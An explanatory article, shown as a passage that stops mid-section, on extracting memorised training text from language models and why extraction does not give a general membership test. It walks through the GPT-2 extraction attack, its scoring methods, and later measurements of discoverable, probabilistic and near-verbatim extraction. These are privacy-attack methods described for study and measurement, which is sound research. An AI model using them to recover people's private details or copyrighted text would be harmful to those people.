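# Training-data extraction from language models, and why it does not give a general membership test

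## What are memorisation, extraction and membership inference?

Training-data extraction means getting a language model to output passages from its training data. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, style and widely known facts. Some of it is very specific, and a suitable prompt can make the model output a software licence, a page of a novel or somebody's phone number exactly as it appeared in the training data.

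This matters to people whose personal details end up in such a collection, and to copyright holders. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) refers to dozens of pending lawsuits over language models. But an author or a patient often wants to know instead whether one particular text was in the training data at all. Researchers call that problem membership inference. Extracting training text from a model solves it for only a small minority of texts, and the explanation begins with how a model assigns probabilities.

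### Probability, loss and perplexity

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

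In this example with invented numbers, we treat "Call me Ishmael", the opening of *Moby-Dick*, as three tokens. A model gives "Call" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of a text, "me" 0.5 after "Call", and "Ishmael" 0.8 after "Call me". The sequence probability is the product, 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008.

The loss is the negative logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms it comes to about 4.83 for the sequence, or 1.61 per token. Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, over and over, so that the loss on the training documents falls. Perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale:

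$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

For the example, this gives exp(1.61) = 5, so the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. If "tomorrow" has a probability of 0.05 after "Call me", then "Call me tomorrow" has a sequence probability of 0.0005 and a perplexity of about 12.6. Low perplexity means high probability. Perplexity is an old measure that is still relevant, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for comparing models from different developers.

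The probability of a sequence shrinks with every token, so it can't be used to compare texts of different lengths. Cooper and colleagues calculate that 50 tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of about 0.5%, and 100 such tokens about 0.0027%. A model that gives a long passage a probability of even one in a thousand is therefore predicting nearly every token with great confidence. Perplexity averages over tokens, which makes it suitable for comparing a short text with a long one.

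### From probabilities to text

A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into a choice of token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the model in the example writes "Ishmael" after "Call me" every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "Ishmael" comes up in 80% of runs. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens at each step, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent.

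The choice of decoding method affects what an experimenter can see. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so it gives one continuation a probability of 1 and every other continuation a probability of 0, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. A passage that the model would produce in a third of its samples can therefore look the same as one it would never produce. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the most probable passage. The 2025 study of books gives an extreme example with two 50-token paths. The first path starts with a token at 99% and continues with 49 tokens at 1% each, for a total probability of about 10<sup>-98</sup>. The second starts with a token at 1% and continues with 49 tokens at 99% each, for a total of about 0.6%. Greedy decoding can follow the first path and miss the second.

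### Three terms

**Memorisation** is a property of the model. A model has memorised a specific training text when it encodes that text in a way that gives it a higher probability than general predictability explains. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continued the numbers from 1 to 100 with high probability and completed a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code. GPT-2 had memorised both in a loose sense, but many documents contain the same information, so these completions are weak evidence about any one of them. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) similarly separates the information a model retains about a specific dataset from what it has learned about the process that generates such data, and counts only the former as unintended memorisation.

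**Extraction** means getting a model to output memorised training text, verbatim or nearly so. Pasting a paragraph into the prompt and asking for it back does not count, since the model is only copying its input. Extraction is narrower than memorisation, because training on a text can clearly change the model's probabilities and still leave the text so unlikely to be output, under every prompt anyone tries, that nobody ever sees it.

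NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes **membership inference** as determining whether a particular record was part of the training dataset. Here the record is a text, which is called a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record is a member reveals their diagnosis. Security researchers call anyone who attempts the inference an attacker, even if that person is the patient or a hired auditor.

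Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from a larger population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and must say whether the example was in the training set. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, had set up a nearly identical game and observed that the attacker can beat chance only through access to the model, because members and non-members come from the same population.

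If a language model's training data contain a copy of an article with one comma changed, it is unclear whether the original counts as "in the training data". Cooper and colleagues settle this by fixing a resolution in advance: a sequence length, a measure of how much two sequences of that length differ, and a tolerance. A sequence is a member if the training data contain any sequence within the tolerance of it. A tolerance of zero gives exact membership. The definition is deliberately strict about non-members, which must have no near-duplicate in the data either.

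### Why extraction and membership inference are different tasks

In extraction, the attacker lets the model generate text freely or gives it the first few words of a document, and the output can be text the attacker has never seen. Membership inference starts with the complete text and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the model was trained on it. Cooper and colleagues call this a one-bit question, and regard extraction as stronger evidence because it yields the sequence itself. According to *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), a membership attack needs candidate texts, whereas extraction needs sufficiently long prefixes and a further check that the output is valid.

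If someone has extracted a text from a model, the model memorised it, and if the model memorised it, the text was a member of the training data. A failure to extract a text does not show whether the model memorised it or whether it was a member. The text may be a non-member, a member that the model did not memorise, or a memorised member that the model did not output with this prompt and decoding rule.

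Extraction and membership inference overlap, which causes some confusion. An attacker who lets a model write freely gets a lot of output, much of it invented, and has to work out which pieces are real training text. Carlini and colleagues describe this step as membership inference in their 2020 paper. But the attacker can rank the output and report only the top pieces, and loses little by missing a memorised passage. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on one particular novel needs an answer for that novel. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) draws the same contrast between memorisation research, which typically looks for some subset of members that a model can reproduce, and membership tests, which must separate all members from all non-members.

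### Measuring a membership test

Most tests compute a score for each text and call the text a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the loss with its sign reversed, so that a text the model predicts well scores high. Here is how one such test might perform on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members with a strict threshold (again, invented numbers):

| | Score above threshold | Score at or below threshold | Total |
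|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, here 20 out of 21, or about 95%.

A positive answer from this test is therefore usually right, but the test gives one for only 21 texts. The other 1,979 include 980 members and 999 non-members, so a text in this group is about as likely to be a member as not. This happens whenever a few members carry a strong signal and the rest carry none. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the scores of members and non-members are mixed together below the top 21.

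Even the 95% depends on an assumption, which is that half the texts are members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a version of precision that takes the actual share of members, *p*, into account:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{TPR}}{p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)\times\text{FPR}}$$

Here TPR and FPR stand for the true-positive and false-positive rates. The precision of the test in the table drops to about 69% if one text in ten is a member, and to about 17% if one in a hundred is. TPR and FPR stay the same, but there are more non-members relative to members, so a larger share of the positives are false.

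Each threshold gives one pair of rates. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds produces a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the test in one number. The AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The test in the table has an AUC of about 0.51 if scores below the threshold carry no information. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the test is hardly better than guessing, and would miss the 20 members that it identifies almost without error.

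Carlini and colleagues argued in 2021 that average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses on everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. An attack can also have higher average accuracy and still fail to identify members reliably. In a test on an image classifier, a loss threshold was 60% accurate on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it ranked as most likely to be members. Its successes came from recognising non-members. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and much later work has done so.

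The false-positive rate in the table is an average over many non-members. In a dispute about a single text, the rate for that text may differ from the average and can't be calculated from a table of counts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, define this single-text rate as the chance that the test would flag that text if the developer had trained the model without it.

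### Overfitting and the average

For some years researchers linked memorisation, extraction and membership inference to overfitting. A model overfits when its loss on new text from the same source (the test loss) is much higher than its loss on the training text. Yeom and colleagues showed that a large gap is enough to make membership inference possible, because a loss threshold can separate members from non-members when members have clearly lower losses. They also proved that a gap is not necessary, by constructing a malicious training procedure whose models generalise almost normally but still let an attacker identify exactly which examples were in the training data.

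The second result had less influence on opinion than the first. Developers often trained large language models for a single pass over huge deduplicated collections, and the two losses were nearly equal, so many people inferred that such models leak essentially nothing. Carlini and colleagues quote the prevailing view in 2020 that copying from any given work was "likely to be, at most, *de minimis*".

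The inference fails because the gap is an average. Suppose a model has a million training documents and a test loss of 3.0 per token. It has memorised 1,000 of the documents, on which its loss is 0.1, and its loss on the other 999,000 is 3.0, the same as on new text. The average training loss is then 2.997, only about 0.1% below the test loss, so the model hardly seems to overfit when judged by the two averages alone. Average leakage is what a model reveals about the typical training sample, and worst-case leakage is what it reveals about the most exposed ones. A model can have almost no average leakage and a great deal of worst-case leakage, as the 2020 attack on GPT-2 set out to demonstrate.

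## How did the first attack recover verbatim text from GPT-2?

Carlini and colleagues released their attack on GPT-2 in December 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference the following August. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) had already described how to extract credit card numbers from a language model trained on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. But earlier attacks either worked on small models trained under artificial conditions or required the attacker to know in advance what kind of secret to look for. The GPT-2 attack targeted a large model that someone else had trained, and searched its output for memorised text of any kind.

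OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from web pages linked on Reddit, which came to 40 GB of text after it removed duplicate documents. It trained models of several sizes on this data. The attack targeted XL (1.5 billion parameters) and also used Small (124 million) and Medium (334 million). GPT-2 suited the researchers because anything they extracted came from the public web. OpenAI had published the models but not the dataset, so the researchers also couldn't accidentally design an attack around knowledge of the training data. They assumed an attacker who can submit text to the model and obtain token probabilities but can't inspect its parameters.

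### Counting documents: *k*-eidetic memorisation

A model that recites a famous software licence does little harm, so the researchers wanted a measure of how rare a memorised text is. They first call a string *s* of *N* tokens extractable if there is some prefix *c* after which *s* is the most probable continuation of that length:

$$s=\arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N}\Pr(s'\mid c)$$

Searching all possible continuations of a long passage for the most likely one is infeasible, so in practice an ordinary decoding method replaces the search. Prompts that ask a model to repeat a text would make every string extractable, so the researchers used only short prefixes.

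A string is ***k*-eidetic memorised** if it is extractable from the model and appears in at most *k* training documents. Eidetic memory is photographic memory. Memorisation is more worrying when *k* is small. A phone number that appears on one web page can be 1-eidetic memorised, while the text of a popular licence only meets the definition for a *k* in the thousands.

The definition counts documents, not occurrences, so a page that prints the same string 300 times still counts as one. OpenAI told the researchers that GPT-2's training had gone through the data about 12 times. Even a string that occurs only once on one page therefore came up about 12 times during training, and one that occurs 300 times on that page came up about 3,600 times.

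Researchers still use the definition. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) applies it to 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens that each occur only once in the training set, which is a much stricter condition than appearing in only one document.

### Generating the samples

The attack generates a large amount of text and then identifies which parts are memorised. In the simplest version, Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 only a start-of-text marker and sampled 256 tokens, each from the 40 most probable. They did this 200,000 times and sorted the results by perplexity.

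The samples with the lowest perplexity included the full MIT licence, the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, and the Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. All of this probably appeared many times in the training data. The samples also lacked variety, and several hundred were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines. Top-40 sampling from an empty prompt favours texts that are probable from the first word onwards, so the same few texts appeared repeatedly.

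The researchers added two sampling methods to get more variety. One uses a temperature that starts at 10, which makes the opening tokens nearly random, and falls to 1 over the first 20 tokens. If the temperature stayed high, the model would soon leave any memorised passage it happened to start. For example, if the higher temperature lowered the probability of each correct token from 99% to 90%, the chance of generating 50 correct tokens in a row would fall from about 61% to 0.5%.

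The other method starts GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens from a random web page. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, rather than from Reddit links, which made overlap with GPT-2's training data less likely. The researchers acknowledged that some overlap might remain, but such short prefixes could reveal very little. Each of the three methods produced 200,000 samples, for 600,000 in total.

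### Why low perplexity is not enough

Sorting by perplexity brings up a lot of text that is not memorised in any interesting sense. Much of it is repetitive. Once "I love you" has appeared several times in a row, GPT-2 gives another "I love you" a probability close to 1, so a sample that only repeats the phrase has a very low perplexity even if no training document contains it. Other samples are predictable because their content, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, appears in many places.

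A text can have low perplexity for several reasons other than memorisation of a rare document. To identify memorised text, Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a second model that was unlikely to have memorised the same document. This second model, called a reference model, indicates how probable the text would be if GPT-2 had not been trained on it. If both models predict a text well, the text is probably just predictable, but if only GPT-2 does, GPT-2 has probably memorised it.

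The reference model doesn't have to be a neural network. The researchers also used zlib, a common compression program, which shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to an earlier occurrence. The compressed size in bits is a crude measure of how unpredictable a text is, and it gives the following score:

$$\text{zlib score}=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity under GPT-2 XL})}{\text{compressed size in bits}}$$

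A low score suggests memorisation. Here is the calculation for three samples of 256 tokens each, with invented numbers:

| Sample | Perplexity | Log of perplexity | Compressed size (bits) | Score × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you", over and over | 1.2 | 0.182 | 240 | 7.6 |
| Memorised list of headlines | 1.5 | 0.405 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| Newly invented story | 12 | 2.485 | 4,400 | 5.6 |

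The repetitive sample ranks first by perplexity alone but last by the zlib score, because zlib compresses it to only 240 bits and dividing by such a small number makes the score large. The headlines rank first by the zlib score because GPT-2 predicts them almost perfectly but zlib can hardly compress them.

The attack uses six scores altogether:

- **Perplexity:** the perplexity of the sample under GPT-2 XL, with no comparison.
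- **Small:** the log-perplexity under GPT-2 XL divided by the log-perplexity under GPT-2 Small.
- **Medium:** the same ratio, with GPT-2 Medium as the reference model.
- **zlib:** the ratio in the example above.
- **Lowercase:** the perplexity of the sample under GPT-2 XL divided by its perplexity after a conversion to lower case. A memorised headline should suffer from the conversion, because the model has learned it with its capital letters.
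- **Window:** the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 XL for any 50 consecutive tokens. This is for samples in which a memorised passage sits between stretches of new text.

GPT-2 Small and Medium are imperfect reference models because OpenAI trained them on the same data as the target. The researchers relied on the conjecture that a smaller model has less capacity to memorise rare text. They also mention training a reference model on entirely separate data, so that both models would be unlikely to have memorised the same rare documents.

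### Checking 1,800 candidates

For each of the 18 combinations of three sampling methods and six scores, the researchers picked 100 samples from the 1,000 with the best scores. They favoured the top of the list, so about a third of the picks came from the best 100. They skipped any sample that shared half or more of its three-word sequences with another sample. One of four authors then searched Google for each of the 1,800 samples and marked it as memorised if a non-trivial part of it matched a web page exactly. Because only part of a sample had to match, the rest of its 256 tokens may be new. Finally, OpenAI compared the samples with the original training data.

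The attack found 604 different memorised samples, or 33.5% of the candidates. The table gives the number found among the 100 candidates for each combination.

| Score | Web-page prefix | Top-40 sampling | Decaying temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 67 | 59 | 46 |
| Lowercase | 60 | 53 | 22 |
| Small | 58 | 41 | 42 |
| Window | 58 | 33 | 28 |
| Medium | 45 | 38 | 33 |
| Perplexity | 39 | 9 | 3 |

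The entries add up to 734, which counts some samples more than once because different scores sometimes picked the same one. The zlib score did best with every sampling method and reached 67% on the samples with a web-page prefix. Perplexity did worst with every method and was nearly useless on the samples without a web-page prefix, at 9% and 3%. So most of the improvement on those samples came from accounting for how predictable a text is in general, which even a compression program with no knowledge of English could usefully estimate.

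Carlini and colleagues call the 67% a true-positive rate, but by the usual definition it is precision. Calculating the true-positive rate would require checking the whole pool for memorised samples that the score had missed. The 67% also applies only to top-ranked text that GPT-2 generated, so it is weak evidence of how well the zlib score would classify an arbitrary text from elsewhere.

The zlib score can help less even on a fairly similar task. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a test on GPT-Neo, an open model, in which the attacker has several candidate continuations of a training text and must choose the right one. Adding zlib to perplexity improved the results only slightly. One plausible reason is that candidates for the same continuation contain less of the repetitive and trivial text that zlib is good at removing.

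The total of 604 is 0.1% of the 600,000 generated samples. Carlini and colleagues describe this as an extremely loose lower bound, because nobody examined the other 598,200. In *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, Carlini (2020) also attributes the limit to the need for manual checking.

A later experiment shows that the bound was loose. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, prompted GPT-2 XL with five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens. They didn't have GPT-2's own training data, so they searched automatically for matches in 9 TB of web text. They found 165,628 different 50-token sequences that the model had reproduced word for word, and about 0.135% of the generated tokens belonged to such a sequence. This total is not directly comparable with the first attack's, because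 the later experiment generated more than six times as much text and one long passage can contain many 50-token sequences. Still, Nasr and colleagues conclude that existing attacks had been recovering much more training text than researchers could verify by hand.

### What the memorised samples contained

Much of the text was fairly ordinary. The largest categories were news (109 samples), log files and error reports (79), licences and terms of use (54), lists of things such as games or countries (54), and forum or wiki entries (53). The researchers also found 46 samples that named individuals outside the news, and 32 with contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. Another 35 contained random strings such as unique identifiers. A sample could fall into several categories.

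A prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg" made GPT-2 produce a real person's full name, email address, phone number and physical address. The person had put these details online as the contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still regard the extraction as a privacy violation, because the model reproduces the information outside the setting for which the person had shared it. Some of the other extracted text had since disappeared from the web, so GPT-2 was now the main way to get it.

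The zlib score had the highest precision, but it was not the best one for finding rare, sensitive text. It mostly found text that is common online, such as headlines and licences, and only one random string, while the Small and Medium scores found 13 and 10. This makes sense because zlib can only exploit repetition within the sample, so it compresses a famous licence about as well as any other English prose. GPT-2 Small has probably memorised the licence as well, so the licence does not stand out in the ratio between the two models. A random identifier from a single web page is more likely to have been memorised by the large model alone.

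Memorised text could also appear in a false context. One sample contained a news report about a real 2013 murder but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Both pieces came from the training data, but no training document had combined them.

The amount of memorised text GPT-2 produced depended heavily on the prompt. Given "3.14159", it continued with the first 25 digits of π under greedy decoding. A search similar to beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at once, produced 500 correct digits. When the researchers changed the prompt to "pi is 3.14159", greedy decoding alone produced 799. The prompt also mattered for the extracted samples. None of the 273 that came from web-page prefixes could be reliably reproduced from the original prefix, but nearly all appeared with high probability when the researchers supplied all the text before the memorised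 part. Some memorised passages were also much longer than the 256-token samples. The researchers recovered an entire 1,450-line file by continuing from a snippet of source code.

### How many repetitions does it take?

Carlini and colleagues used a page on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, to find out how often a text must occur before it can be extracted. The page listed Reddit users and linked to their posts, and it repeated some links many times because many of the users had commented on the same posts. Each link ended in a random-looking six-character ID and a title. GPT-2's training data contained the links only in this document, so the researchers could compare how well the model had memorised links that were repeated different numbers of times.

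They gave each of the three models the text that precedes the ID, generated 10,000 continuations, and checked whether any contained a full link from the page. A lucky guess is very unlikely, because the six-character ID of letters and digits has over two billion possible values and the title must match too. If a link didn't appear, they made the task easier by supplying the ID and using beam search to complete the title. The table shows the outcome for 13 links, where "with help" means that the model produced the link only in the easier version.

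| Occurrences in the document | XL | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with help |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with help | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two links) | yes | with help | no |
| 35 | yes | with help | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17 (two links) | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no |

GPT-2 XL produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. GPT-2 Small produced no links without help, and with help it produced only the one that occurred 359 times. All three models had the same training data, so the larger models memorised more because of their size. It's hard to measure precisely how much more from 13 links in a single document, and the published figures differ. The largest model memorised over 18 times as much as the smallest according to the paper,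 but 10 times as much according to Carlini.

Because training went through the data about 12 times, 33 occurrences in the document correspond to roughly 400 during training. Repetition isn't the only thing that matters, so 33 is not a general threshold. GPT-2 Medium failed on a link with 72 occurrences but succeeded on one with 56. The researchers also extracted an 87-character random string from another document. It occurs only ten times in the training data, or about 120 times over the whole of training. Many of the extracted personal details also appeared in only one document, but Carlini notes that in most of these cases the document contained them several times.

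### Why the average loss gave no warning

The paper's main argument is that a model can memorise text without overfitting. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, at every model size, so it did not overfit by the standards of the time. It had still memorised the passages in the 604 samples. Carlini and colleagues explain this by the abnormally low loss of some individual training examples.

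GPT-2 must predict some individual training passages almost perfectly, because a small gap in loss spread evenly over the training data can't explain the extraction of long, distinctive passages. Suppose, in round numbers, that the loss is 3.0 per token on new text and 2.7 on training text, a gap of 10%. If all training documents had a loss of 2.7, a given passage of 50 tokens would have a probability of exp(−135), or about 10<sup>-59</sup>, and no one would ever see the model produce it. For the passage to come out in about a third of attempts, its loss has to be around 0.02 per token.

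Such passages make up very little of the data. A sample of 256 tokens is about a kilobyte of text, so the 604 samples total roughly 600 kilobytes, or 0.0015% of the 40 GB, even if every one was memorised in full. If GPT-2 had memorised a thousand times as much, that would still be only 1.5% of its training data.

GPT-2 was an imperfect test of whether a model can leak training text without overfitting. A 10% gap is small but not zero, and 12 passes over the data gave the model many chances to memorise a passage already repeated within a document. But the researchers also came across at least one memorised training example from GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger. They had not attacked GPT-3; the example was among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published.

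## How much training text can be extracted from later models?

The attack on GPT-2 did not show how much text the model had memorised in total, because the researchers could only check what it happened to write. The developers of some later models have also published the training data, so memorisation can be measured more directly. An experimenter gives the model the beginning of a passage from the data and checks whether it produces the rest.

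Researchers usually test for **discoverable extraction** by taking a 100-token sequence from the training data, prompting the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and comparing its greedy output with the last 50 (the suffix). The attempt succeeds only if all 50 tokens match. The extraction rate is the share of tested sequences for which it succeeds, so it depends heavily on which sequences the experimenter chose. Rates from different kinds of sequences can't be compared, even for the same model.

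### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured discoverable extraction on a large scale in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB collection of books, web pages, code and other text. Testing all of it on the largest model would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the researchers used samples.

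The researchers deliberately made repeated text heavily overrepresented in their main sample, because very few sequences in the Pile occur hundreds of times and a random sample would include hardly any of them. They grouped sequences by number of occurrences and took 1,000 from each group at each of ten lengths, about 500,000 in total. The suffix was the last 50 tokens of each sequence, or about 25 words, and the prompt was everything before it.

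The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of this sample correctly with a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% with a prompt of 450, so some memorised text can be extracted only when the prompt is long enough. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the rate. The rate also rose with the logarithm of the number of times a sequence occurs in the training data, and the models rarely completed sequences that occur only a few times.

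To check whether better models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The 6% consisted largely of number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Predictable text therefore accounts for only a small part of the 40%.

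To estimate how much of the Pile the models memorised, which the percentages above do not measure, the researchers drew a second sample in which every sequence had the same chance of selection. With a prompt of 950 tokens, the largest model completed 7% of the sequences, the smallest GPT-Neo model 4%, and GPT-2 XL 2%. From these results, they estimated that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL. The earlier figure of 65% is for the same model, and most of the difference between it and the 1% comes from how the researchers chose the sequences.

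The effect of size holds within a family of models but can fail between families. Carlini and colleagues also tested the OPT family, which was trained on deduplicated data that overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller fraction of the Pile sequences than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The researchers couldn't tell whether careful data preparation or the differences between the two datasets caused this.

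The standard test also misses some memorised text because it counts only one suffix as correct for each prompt, and a prompt that occurs in many documents can be followed by different suffixes. In one comparison, for sequences that occur 100 times, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the Pile together with their prompt.

### From a single output to a probability

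Greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, so each sequence is either extracted or not. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the probability that the model produces the suffix when it samples its output.

One of their examples shows how greedy decoding can miss a training sequence that sampling can extract. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, the first 50 tokens of a training sequence. The greedy output matched the suffix for 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. If the model had chosen the correct token there, greedy decoding would have produced the rest of the suffix. With top-40 sampling, the model has a 16.2% probability of producing the whole suffix, so someone who samples repeatedly would see it about once in six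 tries. The standard test still counts the sequence as not extracted.

If a continuation has probability *p*, a single try misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It therefore appears at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this formula to the example and to a continuation with a probability of 0.1%.

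| Number of tries | Chance of seeing it at least once, *p* = 16.2% | Chance of seeing it at least once, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Solving for *n* gives the number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success *q*:

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance of producing the suffix at least once, the example needs 17 tries and the rarer continuation needs 2,995. An experimenter with access to the token probabilities can skip these tries by running the model once on the prefix and suffix together and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. This takes no more compute than the greedy test.

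Hayes and colleagues applied both methods to 10,000 sequences from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. The greedy rate was 1.3% of the sequences for Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% for Pythia 12B. With no limit on the number of tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Hayes and colleagues warn that these sequences may not be representative of the training data as a whole.

The greedy rate can also overstate what users will see. It counts a suffix as extracted if it is the greedy output, even though a chatbot that samples its answers may rarely produce it. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of sequences with at least a 50% chance of appearing reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 tries, or more than 169 if the required chance is 99.9%. The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the emails, but a lower rate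 under probabilistic extraction for every number of tries.

According to Hayes and colleagues, the release reports for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 are among those that use greedy discoverable extraction. The reported rate is the share of the developer's chosen sequences that the model completes in a single deterministic output. Developers draw these sequences from their own training data, so a lower rate in one company's report is weak evidence that its model memorised less than another's. The rate also can't be converted into the chance that a user will encounter memorised text.

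### Counting near-copies

A suffix with one changed comma fails the exact test but could do just as much harm to a copyright holder or to someone whose private details it contains. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations close enough to the original (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). In one example, Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 14.3%. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of getting the exact passage or one of these near-copies is 35.8%. The greedy output is a near-copy, so the standard test would count this passage as not extracted.

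The total probability that a model outputs a near-copy of a sequence is hard to compute because there are so many near-copies. For a suffix of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10<sup>12</sup> versions have at most two substituted tokens. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 outputs per sequence. The researchers instead used a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close to the original. Including the dropped continuations could only increase the sum, so it is a guaranteed lower bound.

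The method increased the extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57% of the tested Wikipedia sequences. For both rates, a sequence counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. Some sequences in the experiments had zero probability of an exact copy but over 85% probability of a near-copy.

### What can someone without the training data find?

Discoverable extraction requires prompts taken from the training data, which an outside attacker may not have. Attacks without such prompts had extracted far less. The 604 samples from GPT-2 are a tiny part of its training data, while the 2022 estimate for the largest GPT-Neo model was at least 1% of its training data. Nasr and colleagues considered two explanations for this gap. Prompts from the training data might extract far more memorised text than any realistic attack could, or the attacks might already have produced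 a lot of training text that nobody could verify.

Their automatic check of GPT-2 XL's output at least partly supports the second explanation. They also recovered verbatim training text from ChatGPT, a deployed chatbot whose training data is secret.

The two approaches measure different things. About 0.135% of the tokens that GPT-2 XL generated belonged to a memorised sequence, which is a share of the model's output, whereas the 1% for GPT-Neo is a share of the training data. A model that only generated copies of one memorised licence would have a very high rate by the first measure and a very low one by the second.

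*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes attacks without the training data as a loose lower bound on total memorisation, and discoverable extraction as a loose upper bound. Discoverable extraction does give an upper estimate of what an outsider could find, since it uses training data that outsiders lack. But it is not an upper bound on total memorisation, because a longer prompt, more tries or a tolerance for near-copies can each reveal more.

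### Whole books from open-weight models

Rates for random sequences are of little use to an author who wants to know about one book. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of 200 individual books could be extracted from 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

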